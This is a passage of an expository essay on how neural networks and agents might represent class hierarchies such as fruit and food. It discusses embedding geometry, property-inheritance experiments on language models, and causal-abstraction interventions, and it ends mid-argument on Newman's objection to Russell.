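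A four-item example shows the effect. Suppose apple and pear are siblings, stone and log are siblings, and all other pairs are cousins. An item has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.2 with its cousins.

| | Apple | Pear | Stone | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pear | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

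Multiplying by this table scales some patterns of numbers over the four items without changing their shape. These patterns are the table's eigenvectors, and the factor that scales each one is its eigenvalue. One such pattern assigns 1 to apple and pear, and −1 to stone and log. The row for apple gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1, the row for pear gives the same, and the other two give −1.1, so the pattern's eigenvalue is 1.1.

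| Apple, pear, stone, log | Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | Nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.1 | Fruit from the rest |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Apple from pear |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | Stone from log |

The broad contrast has a larger eigenvalue than the two narrow ones because siblings are more alike than cousins. If every pair had a similarity of 0.3, the first eigenvalue would still be 1.9, but the other three would all be 0.7, so no contrast would stand out.

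An embedding method such as word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, in effect keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. It therefore captures broad distinctions more strongly than finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any complete tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children, if similarity is positive and falls with distance. They also extend the result to trees with more children per word.

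To test it, they took up to 5,000 trees of 15 words each from WordNet for every top word, and compared the main patterns in the word vectors with the predicted ones. Word2vec-type vectors and Gemma's output vectors both matched the prediction much better than vectors shuffled among the words. They then built artificial vectors from only the fitted exponential curve and applied Park and colleagues' test to them. The difference between the child and parent vectors was nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent vector.

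This weakens the inference from geometry to knowledge. A set of word2vec vectors is a lookup table that contains the arrangement of classes and subclasses but cannot answer a question or choose an action. Finding the same arrangement in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it, though the model may still use it even if it arose for statistical reasons. Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry may be useful and deny only that its usefulness explains why it is there. Their theory applies directly to word2vec, but how training a language model leads to the same pattern remains unexplained. They also left out words with more than one sense, and a language model has to use context to tell those senses apart.

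In the foraging game, the equivalent of co-occurrence is objects appearing near each other. If the designer plants apple and pear trees side by side, an agent that learns to predict what it will see next could develop similar activations for apples and pears because of their location. To check, a tester could train a second agent on levels where apples lie among stones and pears among logs. If the second agent's activations still group apples with pears, the fruits' effect on energy is a more likely reason than their location.

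*A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) had already shown that some networks learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. It analysed simple networks that learn from labelled examples which properties each item has, such as that a canary can fly. The time such a network needs to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength in the data, so it separates plants from animals, the stronger pattern, before it separates birds from fish. If the similarities in the four-item table came from shared properties, the strengths would be the square roots of the eigenvalues, about 1.05 for the broad contrast and 0.71 for the narrow ones. The network would learn to tell fruit from the rest in about two thirds of the time it needed to tell apples from pears.

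An agent that learns from rewards might follow the same order, though the theory does not cover such agents. It would first separate things that restore energy from things that do not, and might never go on to separate apples from pears. The order of learning still would not show that one concept's representation contains the other's, because a network may learn about food before apples and never connect the two.

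### Distance and direction

Distances between concepts and counts of how often two words occur together are both symmetric, so no single distance or count can show which of two concepts is more general. A full set of distances isn't enough either. For example, a small hierarchy might place food above fruit, and fruit above apple and pear. Food, apple and pear are then each one link from fruit and two links from one another. If apple is put at the top instead, with the same links, fruit becomes a kind of apple, and food and pear become kinds of fruit, but all the distances stay the same.

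The more general word is not always the more central one. In this hierarchy the most central word is "fruit", which is closest to all the others, and "food" is no more central than "pear". In the theory of Nava and Wyart, the strongest pattern depends only on a word's level in the tree, so it could in principle distinguish general words from specific ones, but in their example of plants and animals it was nearly constant across levels.

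Park and colleagues' right-angle test gives different results depending on which concept is treated as the parent, because it compares the parent's vector with the difference between the two vectors. With food at (1, 0) and apple at (1, 1), the cosine is 0 when food is the parent and −0.71 when apple is. A tester could therefore run the test both ways on each pair. The child's vector is also longer, but the size of the word lists alone can cause this, since an average over many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average over few. For example, with 200 words in one class and 50 in another, the larger class's average is half as long. WordNet's general classes have more words because they include those of their subclasses, so a tester would have to compare the lengths with those from shuffled words.

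Another option is to build the direction into the space. *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) presents a method that places words in a three-dimensional version of the spacetime of special relativity. In that geometry, one point can lie in another's future, but two points can't each lie in the other's future. The method reproduced WordNet's hierarchy of mammals perfectly, including the entries with more than one parent, so three dimensions are enough to represent a large hierarchy and its direction. But the method learned from word pairs already in the right order, so its success isn't evidence that a network would find the order by itself.

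The foraging agent never receives such pairs. It encounters food without apples whenever it finds a pear, but it never encounters an apple that is not food. This asymmetry is the only evidence in its experience of which concept is a kind of the other, and the counts in both directions measure whether its activations preserve the asymmetry.

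## Whether facts about a class are applied to its members

Someone who learns that food spoils does not have to learn it separately for apples. To test a system for this kind of inheritance, a tester can teach it a new fact about a class and check whether it applies the fact to a member. She can also teach it that a new item belongs to the class and check whether it treats the item like the other members. In both tests, she has to keep the conclusion out of the training, because a system that has already seen apples spoil may recall that rather than infer it.

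In the foraging game, the designer could change the rules so that food spoils after ten turns on the ground and then restores nothing. The agent can see how long each object has lain there. It practises on levels with pears but no apples until it leaves old pears alone. The designer then freezes the weights and brings the apples back. If the agent leaves old apples but eats fresh ones, it has applied to apples what it learned only from pears. Without the freeze, it could learn to avoid old apples by eating a few.

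She needs two comparisons. The first is with a second agent, which practised with pears that never spoil and should keep eating old apples. If it avoids them too, the lesson about pears is not the reason the first agent avoids them. The second comparison adds round red tokens that open a gate and work at any age. An agent that avoids old tokens has learned to avoid old things in general, or old things that look like fruit.

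A failure is harder to interpret, because the fact that pears spoil doesn't imply that apples do. The agent has to guess that all food spoils, and pears alone are weak evidence for that. A better game would have twenty foods and show the agent eighteen of them spoiling. The other two would be apples and honey, which the agent knows only from earlier levels, and honey would never spoil. If the agent then leaves old honey lying, it makes a mistake that its experience of honey gave it no reason to make.

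Children make mistakes of this kind. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) recounts an experiment in which Rochel Gelman showed preschoolers pictures of unfamiliar things and asked whether each could go down a hill by itself. One three-year-old said that an echidna could, because it had feet. When the experimenter asked the child to point to the feet, the child couldn't see them. The child had most likely recognised the echidna as an animal and assumed it had feet, as animals usually do.

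### Two ways to inherit a property

In the late 1960s, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store a class hierarchy and look facts up in it. In their model, a semantic network, "canary" links to "bird" and "bird" links to "animal". Each property is stored at the most general class that has it, so singing is stored at "canary", wings at "bird", and skin at "animal". To decide whether a canary has skin, the model checks "canary", then "bird", then "animal", where it finds the answer. A new fact about animals has to be stored only once, at "animal", for every kind of animal to inherit it.

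Collins and Quillian reasoned that each link takes time to cross, so people should be faster to confirm that a canary can sing than that it has skin. Their 1969 experiment found this, but Rogers and McClelland report that in later experiments the advantage could disappear once the experimenters controlled for factors such as how familiar each property was. People are also faster to confirm that a chicken is an animal than that it is a bird, although in the theory the path to "animal" leads through "bird". These timings are evidence against the theory as an account of people, but they don't rule out a machine that works this way, and a reasoning program with a TBox does something quite similar.

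The alternative is a neural network with no single place where facts about birds are stored. Geoffrey Hinton built an early version in 1981 and chose its internal activations by hand. David Rumelhart's simpler version, from around 1990, learned them from its errors. Rumelhart's network takes in an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and outputs the matching properties, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Internally, it turns each item into a short list of activations. Robins and canaries share most of their properties, so training gives them similar lists. The word "bird" appears only among the outputs, as another property of a canary.

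Suppose someone adds a sparrow to the trained network and teaches it only that a sparrow is a bird, adjusting just the weights that produce the sparrow's own list until the network outputs "bird". The sparrow's list will then probably be close to those of the robin and the canary, because the network produces "bird" from those lists. The remaining weights already turn such lists into "fly" and "wings", so they do the same for the sparrow. The sparrow thus inherits the properties of birds without the network looking anything up under "bird".

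### Dolphins and fruit that looks like stone

Both mechanisms give the same answer for a sparrow. To tell the mechanisms apart, a tester needs members of a class that do not resemble its typical members, and non-members that do.

| New fact and test item | Stored hierarchy | Similarity of appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals have a certain bone. Does a dolphin? | Yes | Probably not, since it looks like a fish |
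| Food spoils. Does a grey fruit that looks like a stone? | Yes | No |
| Food spoils. Does a token that looks like an apple? | No | Yes |

However, a network can rely on similarities other than appearance. If Rumelhart's network had learned that dolphins breathe air and suckle their young, its list of activations for "dolphin" might be closer to the one for "cow" than to the one for "salmon", and it would get the first case right. A right answer therefore rules out similarity of appearance as the explanation, but not similarity of learned activations.

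A finer test is whether the agent applies a property equally to all members of a class. A lookup gives every member the property to the same degree, whereas generalisation by similarity favours typical members. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, though they agreed that both were birds. The kind of similarity that matters can also depend on the class. Rogers and McClelland describe a study in which three- and four-year-olds learned that a toy alligator liked to eat a certain wax object, and guessed that it would also eat others of the same colour. When they heard instead that the alligator liked to play with the object, they generalised by shape.

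Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, ran the comparison on four language models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Each question gave a class an invented property and asked whether another kind of thing had it too. For example, if birds are "daxable", are robins daxable? Because the word has no meaning, the models could not have read the answer in their training data. The researchers paired each of 44 general classes with its members and with an equal number of non-members, half of them similar to the class and half not. One of their two similarity measures was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. On this measure, eagles score 0.95 for similarity to "bird", bees 0.92, penguins 0.82 and cabinets 0.08. A system that relied only on this similarity would be more likely to apply the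 property to bees than to penguins.

The models mostly went by class, with answers that matched class membership in 79 to 85 per cent of these pairs. On average they leaned towards yes for members, including dissimilar ones, and towards no for non-members, though one of the four, Llama 3 8B, leaned towards yes for similar non-members. Within each group, the models said yes more confidently for more similar items. The correlation between confidence and similarity was between 0.59 and 0.68, but this overstates the role of similarity because the researchers placed "bird" at the average position of the individual birds, which makes birds similar to "bird" by construction.

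A plain lookup would treat penguins exactly like eagles, and similarity as people judge it would favour bees over penguins, so neither explains these results. But a network like Rumelhart's could still produce them if penguins were closer than bees to the other birds in its activations. When Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on the activations, they could not cleanly separate the effects of class membership and similarity either.

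### Finding the link in different words

A model can apply facts about birds to robins only if it connects robins with birds. Earlier studies tested for that connection, usually in BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. In 2020, Allyson Ettinger found that BERT was good at supplying the more general noun, or hypernym, according to *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023). Ravichander and colleagues added a consistency check the same year. A model that completes "a robin is a" with "bird", for example, should also complete "robins are" with "birds". According to *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024), Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT's success on the original test did not reflect a systematic grasp of the relation. A model that supplies the hypernym in one phrasing but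 not in another may have learned a common phrase rather than the relation.

A clumsy question can also make a model seem to know less than it does. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, asked several models for the superclasses of 701 classes in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. With prompts the researchers wrote themselves, one version of BERT ranked a correct answer first in 15 per cent of cases. When a program tuned part of the prompt on ten examples, the figure rose to 38 per cent. Guessing the most frequent answers gave 8 per cent. Ten examples cannot teach a model hundreds of other superclasses, so BERT must already have had much of this knowledge.

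*Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can infer that one class in a formal ontology is a kind of another. Its test, OntoLAMA, gives a model two classes, C and D, and has it choose between words such as "yes" and "no" to connect "it is a C" with "it is a D". In pilot experiments, this worked better than stating outright that C is a kind of D.

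An ontology may fail to imply C ⊑ D because it is incomplete, so He and colleagues used a pair as a negative example only if the two classes had no named subclass in common and adding an axiom declaring them disjoint caused no contradiction. About half of these pairs were siblings, which are harder to reject than two random classes.

OntoLAMA also includes classes with a description instead of a name. FoodOn, an ontology of food, defines a sunflower seed as a seed that derives from the plant *Helianthus annuus*. A program turns such definitions into English and creates negative examples by changing one part, such as "seed" to "fruit". The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, on FoodOn and on the Gene Ontology, which covers genes and their functions. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

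| Training examples per answer | FoodOn, names | FoodOn, descriptions | Gene Ontology, names | Gene Ontology, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.1 | 56.1 | 54.6 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 64.1 | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| 32 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 87.7 | 81.6 |
| 128 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 |
| All available | 98.7 | 95.8 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

FoodOn has about 31,000 classes, so 128 examples of each answer cover only a small fraction of them. The steep rise therefore means either that the examples brought out knowledge the first prompts had missed, or that they taught the model a trick that works across the ontology. One possible trick is to look for shared words, since "sunflower seed" contains the name of its parent. A classifier using word2vec's fixed word vectors reached only 71 per cent on FoodOn names with the same 128 examples, so any trick would have to be one that this classifier could not learn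 from them. The scores in the last row are the weakest evidence of what the original model knew, because by then it had trained on many more pairs from the same ontology, ranging from about 3,800 for FoodOn's descriptions to more than 760,000 for the names in either ontology.

### Chains and distractors

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could combine two links. They replaced the lowest class with a meaningless symbol so that the models could not have memorised the conclusion. For instance, a model given "X is a subclass of person" and "person is a subclass of animal" should conclude that X is a subclass of animal. BERT and RoBERTa did this imperfectly. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which came out during the study, chose the right class from 20 options in 97 per cent of cases when the prompt stated both links.

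When the prompt stated only the lower link, ChatGPT was right 92 per cent of the time if it had correctly answered a separate question about the upper link, and 21 per cent of the time if it had not. Some of this gap may be due to easier questions in the first group. Even so, ChatGPT clearly used links that the prompt left out. But it could have done so without any reasoning about X, since it may associate "person" with "animal" whatever else the sentence contains.

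*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) had already introduced a test that closes this loophole. It compared the probabilities that 22 models gave to a property in two contexts that differed as little as possible. It started with known animals, then used an invented animal that belongs to a known kind, and finally two invented animals of different kinds. In the last test, both kinds appear in the text, so the model has to keep track of which animal belongs to which kind.

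| Test | The model should favour | Over | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known animal | An eagle can fly | An ostrich can fly | 67.1 |
| One new animal | A wug is an eagle, so a wug can fly | A wug is an ostrich, so a wug can fly | 68.9 |
| Two new animals, the relevant one second | A dax is an ostrich, a wug is an eagle, so a wug can fly | The same, ending with "a dax can fly" | 59.2 |
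| Two new animals, the relevant one first | A wug is an eagle, a dax is an ostrich, so a wug can fly | The same, ending with "a dax can fly" | 47.2 |

The order in which the animals were mentioned made a large difference, particularly for models that read from left to right, although it would make none to a lookup in a hierarchy. A model that always assigned the property to the animal mentioned last would score 100 per cent in the third row and 0 in the fourth. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, scored about 24 per cent in the fourth row, even on items where it had the known animal right. Larger left-to-right models did worse than smaller ones, and in a smaller trial even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored below chance.

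The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. When a model was wrong about the known animal, it was still right about the new one 41 per cent of the time. In those cases it is unlikely to have inferred the new animal's property from what it knew about eagles, for example, because it did not attribute that property to eagles.

Misra and colleagues gave their models no instructions or worked examples, and acknowledge that larger models might do better with them. They also did not test whether the same distractors mislead people. Their models, like BERT and the first ChatGPT, are now several generations old, so their scores reflect what such models could do at the time. The test design is still useful because a model cannot pass by associating "eagle" with "fly".

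### Negation and exceptions

A single correct answer can be luck, so testers also check whether a model's answers agree with one another. A model that accepts that apples are fruit and that fruit is food should accept that apples are food. A model that says yes to everything passes this check, so testers also have to include negative questions. A model told that a mysterious object is not food should conclude that it is not an apple, but one that always says yes will get this wrong. Wu and colleagues cite studies from 2020 that found early language models were weak at handling negation.

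Exceptions add a further difficulty when general statements are read as defaults, because a more specific statement then overrides a more general one. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses patterns with several layers of exceptions. In one, animals do not fly, birds are animals that do, and ostriches are birds that do not. It follows that birds other than ostriches fly, and that animals other than birds do not. If the premises also say that bats fly, the second conclusion must exclude bats too, while the first stays the same. A model that only counts how often "fly" appears with "not" is unlikely to get both conclusions right.

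*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own problems, tests how models handle exceptions introduced one at a time. It sets up a chain or branching tree of classes, asks whether a conclusion about one item holds, and then adds information. The model answers yes, no or unknown after each addition. Some additions block inheritance at one class, which should affect everything below that class but nothing beside it.

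Suppose that grapes are fresh fruit, raisins are dried fruit, and both fresh and dried fruit are food, which spoils. If the model then learns that dried fruit no longer inherits this property, it should withdraw its conclusion that raisins spoil but keep its conclusion that grapes do. A system with a stored hierarchy can do this by removing one link. A system that generalises by similarity has no such link, and because raisins taste and smell much like grapes, what it learns about one could easily affect its conclusions about the other.

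### Classes that nobody names

Most of these tests state the new fact in the prompt. The foraging agent has to learn it by playing, and the closest experiment on language models puts the new facts in the training data. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) continued training two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, on ordinary text with a few per cent of invented facts mixed in.

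The facts concerned eight entities with made-up names, arranged in a tree with three levels of branching. The text never mentioned the tree or named a class. It only listed properties, and entities on the same branch had more of them in common. One further property, P, appeared with a single entity, much as the foraging agent saw only pears spoil. The researchers then measured how likely the model thought P was for that entity's closest sibling, E, which had never appeared with it. For comparison they used control properties C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which had appeared with one entity from outside the pair. Their measure, averaged over several ways of wording the sentence, is

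induction advantage = log p(P | E) − average of log p(Cᵢ | E).

If the model gives P a probability of 2 per cent for E and gives each control property 0.5 per cent, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39. An advantage of zero means that properties transfer no more easily within the pair than from outside it.

The advantage became positive during training. It disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so that nothing indicated which entities belonged together, and it faded when they stopped supplying the invented facts. The models' activations came to reflect the tree, as Saxe and colleagues' theory of simpler networks predicts. The researchers reconstructed the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B, and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M, by grouping entities with similar activations. They could not do this before the models had trained on the facts.

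So a network can extend a fact to other members of a class even if the class has no name and the network was never told about it. But the experiment does not show whether the network relies on a stored hierarchy or on similarity. Only shared properties define the classes, so every entity resembles its own class most, and none is like the dolphin, which looks more like a fish than like most mammals. A network like Rumelhart's would be enough to explain the result.

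The advantage was weaker in larger models trained on the same invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately and so gain less from grouping the entities, and in the Pythia family the larger models did memorise faster. If the same is true of agents, an agent with plenty of capacity and only a few foods to learn about might well form a separate habit for each, as the sceptic supposed. A longer period of ordinary training beforehand mostly strengthened the advantage.

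The prompt could also override what a model had learned in training. After a few repetitions of sentences that implied a different grouping, the models generalized a new property according to that grouping. Testers therefore have to watch what their questions about a class imply.

### Answers and actions

The models in these experiments answered questions or assigned probabilities to sentences. None had to act on facts about a class, so the results may not hold for an agent that moves and eats. The difference between answering and acting is easiest to study in a language model that controls an agent by reading a description of the grid each turn and writing the next move, because a tester can both question the model and watch it play.

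Suppose she tells the model that food spoils after ten turns, asks whether apples do, and gets the answer yes. This doesn't show that the model will leave old apples alone, for at least two reasons. Her question came right after a sentence about food and mentioned spoiling, whereas during play the model reads only that an apple has lain to the north for fourteen turns. It has to infer without a cue that the apple is food and has therefore spoiled. Even if it does, other influences on its choices may outweigh that inference, such as a long record in the prompt of apples that restored energy.

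A researcher can locate the source of a failure by comparing three results. She asks the model whether old apples are worth eating. She also has it play two sets of games, telling it in one that apples spoil and in the other only that food does. Suppose it always answers the question correctly, but leaves 95 per cent of old apples alone in the first set and 50 per cent in the second. The first set shows that it can act on a fact about spoiling, so the failure is in reliably applying the fact about food to apples while it plays. If it ate most of the old apples in both sets, the problem would be in acting on what it had read, and the results would not show whether it applies facts about food to apples.

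The original foraging agent cannot answer questions, so its moves are the only behaviour to test. If it avoided old apples after seeing many other foods spoil, that would be good evidence of inheritance, provided that it still fetched old tokens and ate things that look like old grey stones no more readily than old pears.

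## Whether the class representation changes what the agent does

Information that a researcher can read from a network's activations may have little effect on the network's output, as Sakata and colleagues showed by intervening on language models. To test whether the agent uses the information, she has to change whether its state registers food and see whether its treatment of apples changes as predicted. She needs to make the prediction beforehand, because almost any large change to a network's activations will alter its behaviour somehow. The usual method is to write a short algorithm that uses the concept and check whether changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes inside the algorithm.

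### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory behind this method. An algorithm calculates each of its named variables from earlier ones, and a network does the same with its activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

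Take the version of the foraging game in which eating at full energy is harmful, and an agent that has learned to eat only when hungry. It might be following this algorithm:

1. Set *kind of object* to apple, pear, stone or log, depending on what lies ahead.
2. Set *is food* to yes if *kind of object* is apple or pear, and otherwise to no.
3. Eat the object if *is food* is yes and energy is low. Otherwise pass it by.

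A rival algorithm has a separate rule for each of the four kinds of food. It produces the same moves as the first algorithm in every situation, and differs only in lacking the variable *is food*, which someone could change in the first algorithm.

To compare the first algorithm with the network, the researcher needs an alignment. The alignment assigns each variable its own set of activations, with no overlaps, and leaves the remaining activations unassigned. For example, she might assign *kind of object* to twenty activations in the second layer and *is food* to three in the fourth. The alignment also matches settings of the activations to values of the variable, so some settings of the three activations for *is food* count as yes and others as no.

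She then carries out interchange interventions. She runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations assigned to a variable. She runs it again on another input, the base, overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones, and lets the later layers continue from there. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. These are some of the swaps for *is food*:

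| Base input | Source input | *Is food* after the swap | Output of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, low energy | Apple, low energy | Yes | Eat the stone |
| Apple, low energy | Stone, low energy | No | Pass the apple by |
| Apple, low energy | Pear, low energy | Yes | Eat the apple |
| Stone, low energy | Apple, full energy | Yes | Eat the stone |

The third swap should change nothing, so it tests whether swapping itself disrupts the agent's behavior. The fourth tests whether the copied activations represent food or the agent's decision about eating. In the source run, the agent is full and doesn't eat the apple. If the activations hold that decision, the agent won't try to eat the stone either, but if they represent food, it will.

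The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An exact abstraction requires agreement on every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers usually accept an approximate one for large networks. Like probe scores, these scores need a baseline. If the agent is always hungry and the four kinds of object are equally common, half of all random swaps leave *is food* unchanged, so activations that have no effect on the agent's choices would score 50 per cent.

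Swapping also has one advantage over deleting the food pattern, which is that it puts in a value the network itself produced. Neither method can leave the apple pattern intact if the representation of apples contains that of food. With food at (1, 0) and apple at (1, 1), as in the earlier example of perpendicular vectors, deleting the food part of an apple leaves (0, 1), the part that distinguishes apples from other food. A probe that measures activations along the apple vector then gives half its previous reading. A swap between an apple run and a stone run has the same effect on the apple.

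### What may count as one variable

The result can depend on which activations the researcher treats as a single variable. Suppose the agent with separate habits is always hungry and eats when either its apple signal or its pear signal is above 0.75. The signals are (1, 0) for an apple, (0, 1) for a pear, and (0, 0) for a stone or a log.

If the researcher assigns *is food* to the two signals together, the swaps give the right result 100 per cent of the time. Copying both signals from an apple run into a stone run makes the agent eat the stone, and copying both from a stone run into a pear run makes it refuse the pear. However, nothing in this network groups apples with pears before the agent acts, and the researcher grouped them herself when she put their signals into one set.

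She could instead assign *is food* to the sum of the two signals and leave their difference alone. Copying the sum from an apple run into a stone run turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). Neither signal is above 0.75, so the agent ignores the stone, and the swap fails. The outputs agree for twelve of the sixteen combinations of base and source, or 75 per cent, and no other single direction does better. In the agent whose apple and pear signals feed a shared food signal, the shared signal scores 100 per cent. The test therefore distinguishes the two agents if *is food* has to be a single direction, but not if it can be any set of activations.

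Geiger and colleagues call a swap like the one with the sum a distributed interchange intervention. The researcher applies a reversible transformation to the activations, here into a sum and a difference, swaps part of the result, and then reverses the transformation. Transforming the activations first is useful because networks often represent a concept across many activations that also help represent other concepts.

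They also discuss how finely to divide a variable's values, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, "because it was food" is a better explanation of why the foraging agent ate an apple than "because it was an apple". But this also holds for the agent with separate habits, since it too would have eaten a pear. Changing the object in front of the agent can show which classes matter to its behaviour, but not whether it has an internal variable for them.

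### A variable for "more general than"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used interchange interventions to look for a class relation in BERT, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, replacing it with a more general or more specific word from WordNet. For example, if the children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Negation reverses the inference, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

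A three-step algorithm solves every pair:

1. Set *lexrel* to the relation between the two words, that is, which is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Output the result.

After standard training, BERT was right on 94.4 per cent of the pairs without "not" and only 2.2 per cent of those with it. It evidently had information about the words but treated the negated sentences as if "not" were absent. The researchers then trained it on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others that changed different words. It scored 90 per cent, so it had learned more than a list of word pairs.

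To test whether BERT had a variable like *lexrel*, they considered 36 places in the network, twelve layers at each of three positions (the two changed words and a marker at the start of the input). Small linear probes could read *lexrel* at 34 of the 36, which did little to narrow the search. The probes also could not show which places, if any, affected BERT's answers.

After random trials at all 36 places, the researchers thoroughly tested the most promising one, the third layer at the changed word in the second sentence. Suppose the base pair is the one about not holding plants or flowers, in which the second word is more specific, and the source is a pair in which the second word is more general, such as "pugs" and "dogs". If the copied activations hold *lexrel*, BERT should stop accepting the inference about flowers. If the source is instead another pair with a more specific second word,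 its answer should stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues made this swap for every combination of two examples, about seven million swaps. The results did not match the algorithm across the whole dataset, so they searched for groups of examples within which every swap matched. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The word "partially" in the paper's title refers to this limited match. In the largest group, which is less than 4 per cent of the dataset, BERT's activations at that place behave like the variable *lexrel*.

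Luck probably doesn't explain the matches, even though the researchers chose the groups because they matched. They calculated that if the swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be below one in a hundred million. The largest group also includes only 13 of the 69 different words on the more specific side of the pairs, which they describe as covering a coherent area of meaning. A group that matched by luck would probably have been more mixed.

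But the swaps could have systematic effects that are unrelated to *lexrel*. In a small vocabulary, activations that only mark "dogs" and "trees" as general words could produce the same results as activations that mark them as more general than the other word in the pair. The difference matters because "dog" is more general than "pug" but more specific than "animal". A better test would use a group in which the same word appears on both sides of the relation.

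The failures on the rest of the dataset are not strong evidence against a variable either. BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences, and the researchers fully tested only one place, where they swapped all the activations at once. Their search could also have missed larger groups. The study gives good evidence that BERT uses something like the relation for some words, but it doesn't show how far this extends.

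### Changing an agent's plans

The most thorough interventions on an agent that acts come from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its actions would do. They looked for two concepts, which apply to each square of the grid:

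- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The agent has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square. The researchers used linear probes that each read one square's activations in one layer. With five possible answers, such a probe has 32 × 5 = 160 adjustable weights, too few to compute a plan by itself. The probes predicted both concepts far better than linear probes that read the puzzle directly. Probes that also read the eight neighbouring squares, with 1,440 weights, did very little better, so the agent evidently stores the information about a square at that square.

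Training such a probe produces a vector for each answer. The researchers added these vectors to the agent's activations while it played. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box, and the agent normally chose the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with random vectors of similar length.

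| Successful interventions (per cent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, vectors from probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, vectors from probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success also varied widely from one set of vectors to another. This comparison makes the 56 per cent for boxes in the first layer less impressive than it would look alone. The vectors from the probes still did better in every layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent's activations on other squares also changed to fit the new route, which suggests that the vectors changed the agent's plan and not just its next move.

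These are planning concepts, not classes of object. "The agent will step here from the left" describes the agent's future behaviour, and neither concept is a kind of the other. The experiment shows that simple directions in an agent's activations can control what it does over a whole game, but it does not show that any agent uses a class in this way.

The same method could be used on a foraging agent that stores information square by square. A researcher would find a direction for food, add it to what the agent stores for a square with a stone, and see whether the agent tries to eat the stone. The Sokoban result suggests that a probe trained to find food might instead find where the agent plans to go, because a hungry agent goes to food. The researcher would therefore have to train and test the probe on turns when the agent is full, as in the fourth swap in the table for *is food*.

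### Newman and Putnam

All these tests depend on a mapping between concepts and activations, which the researcher chooses. The strongest objection to them is that a researcher with enough freedom in choosing the mapping can find any structure in any network. Philosophers made a similar argument long before anyone studied neural networks this way.

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. We know that its parts stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what the parts or the relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

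1. On Russell's view, what we know is that some relation among the parts of the world has a certain structure.
2. Any set of pairs of things counts as a relation between them.
3. Given enough things, we can always choose a set of pairs that has the structure in question.
4. Russell's claim is therefore true of any world with enough things in it, and tells us only how many there are.

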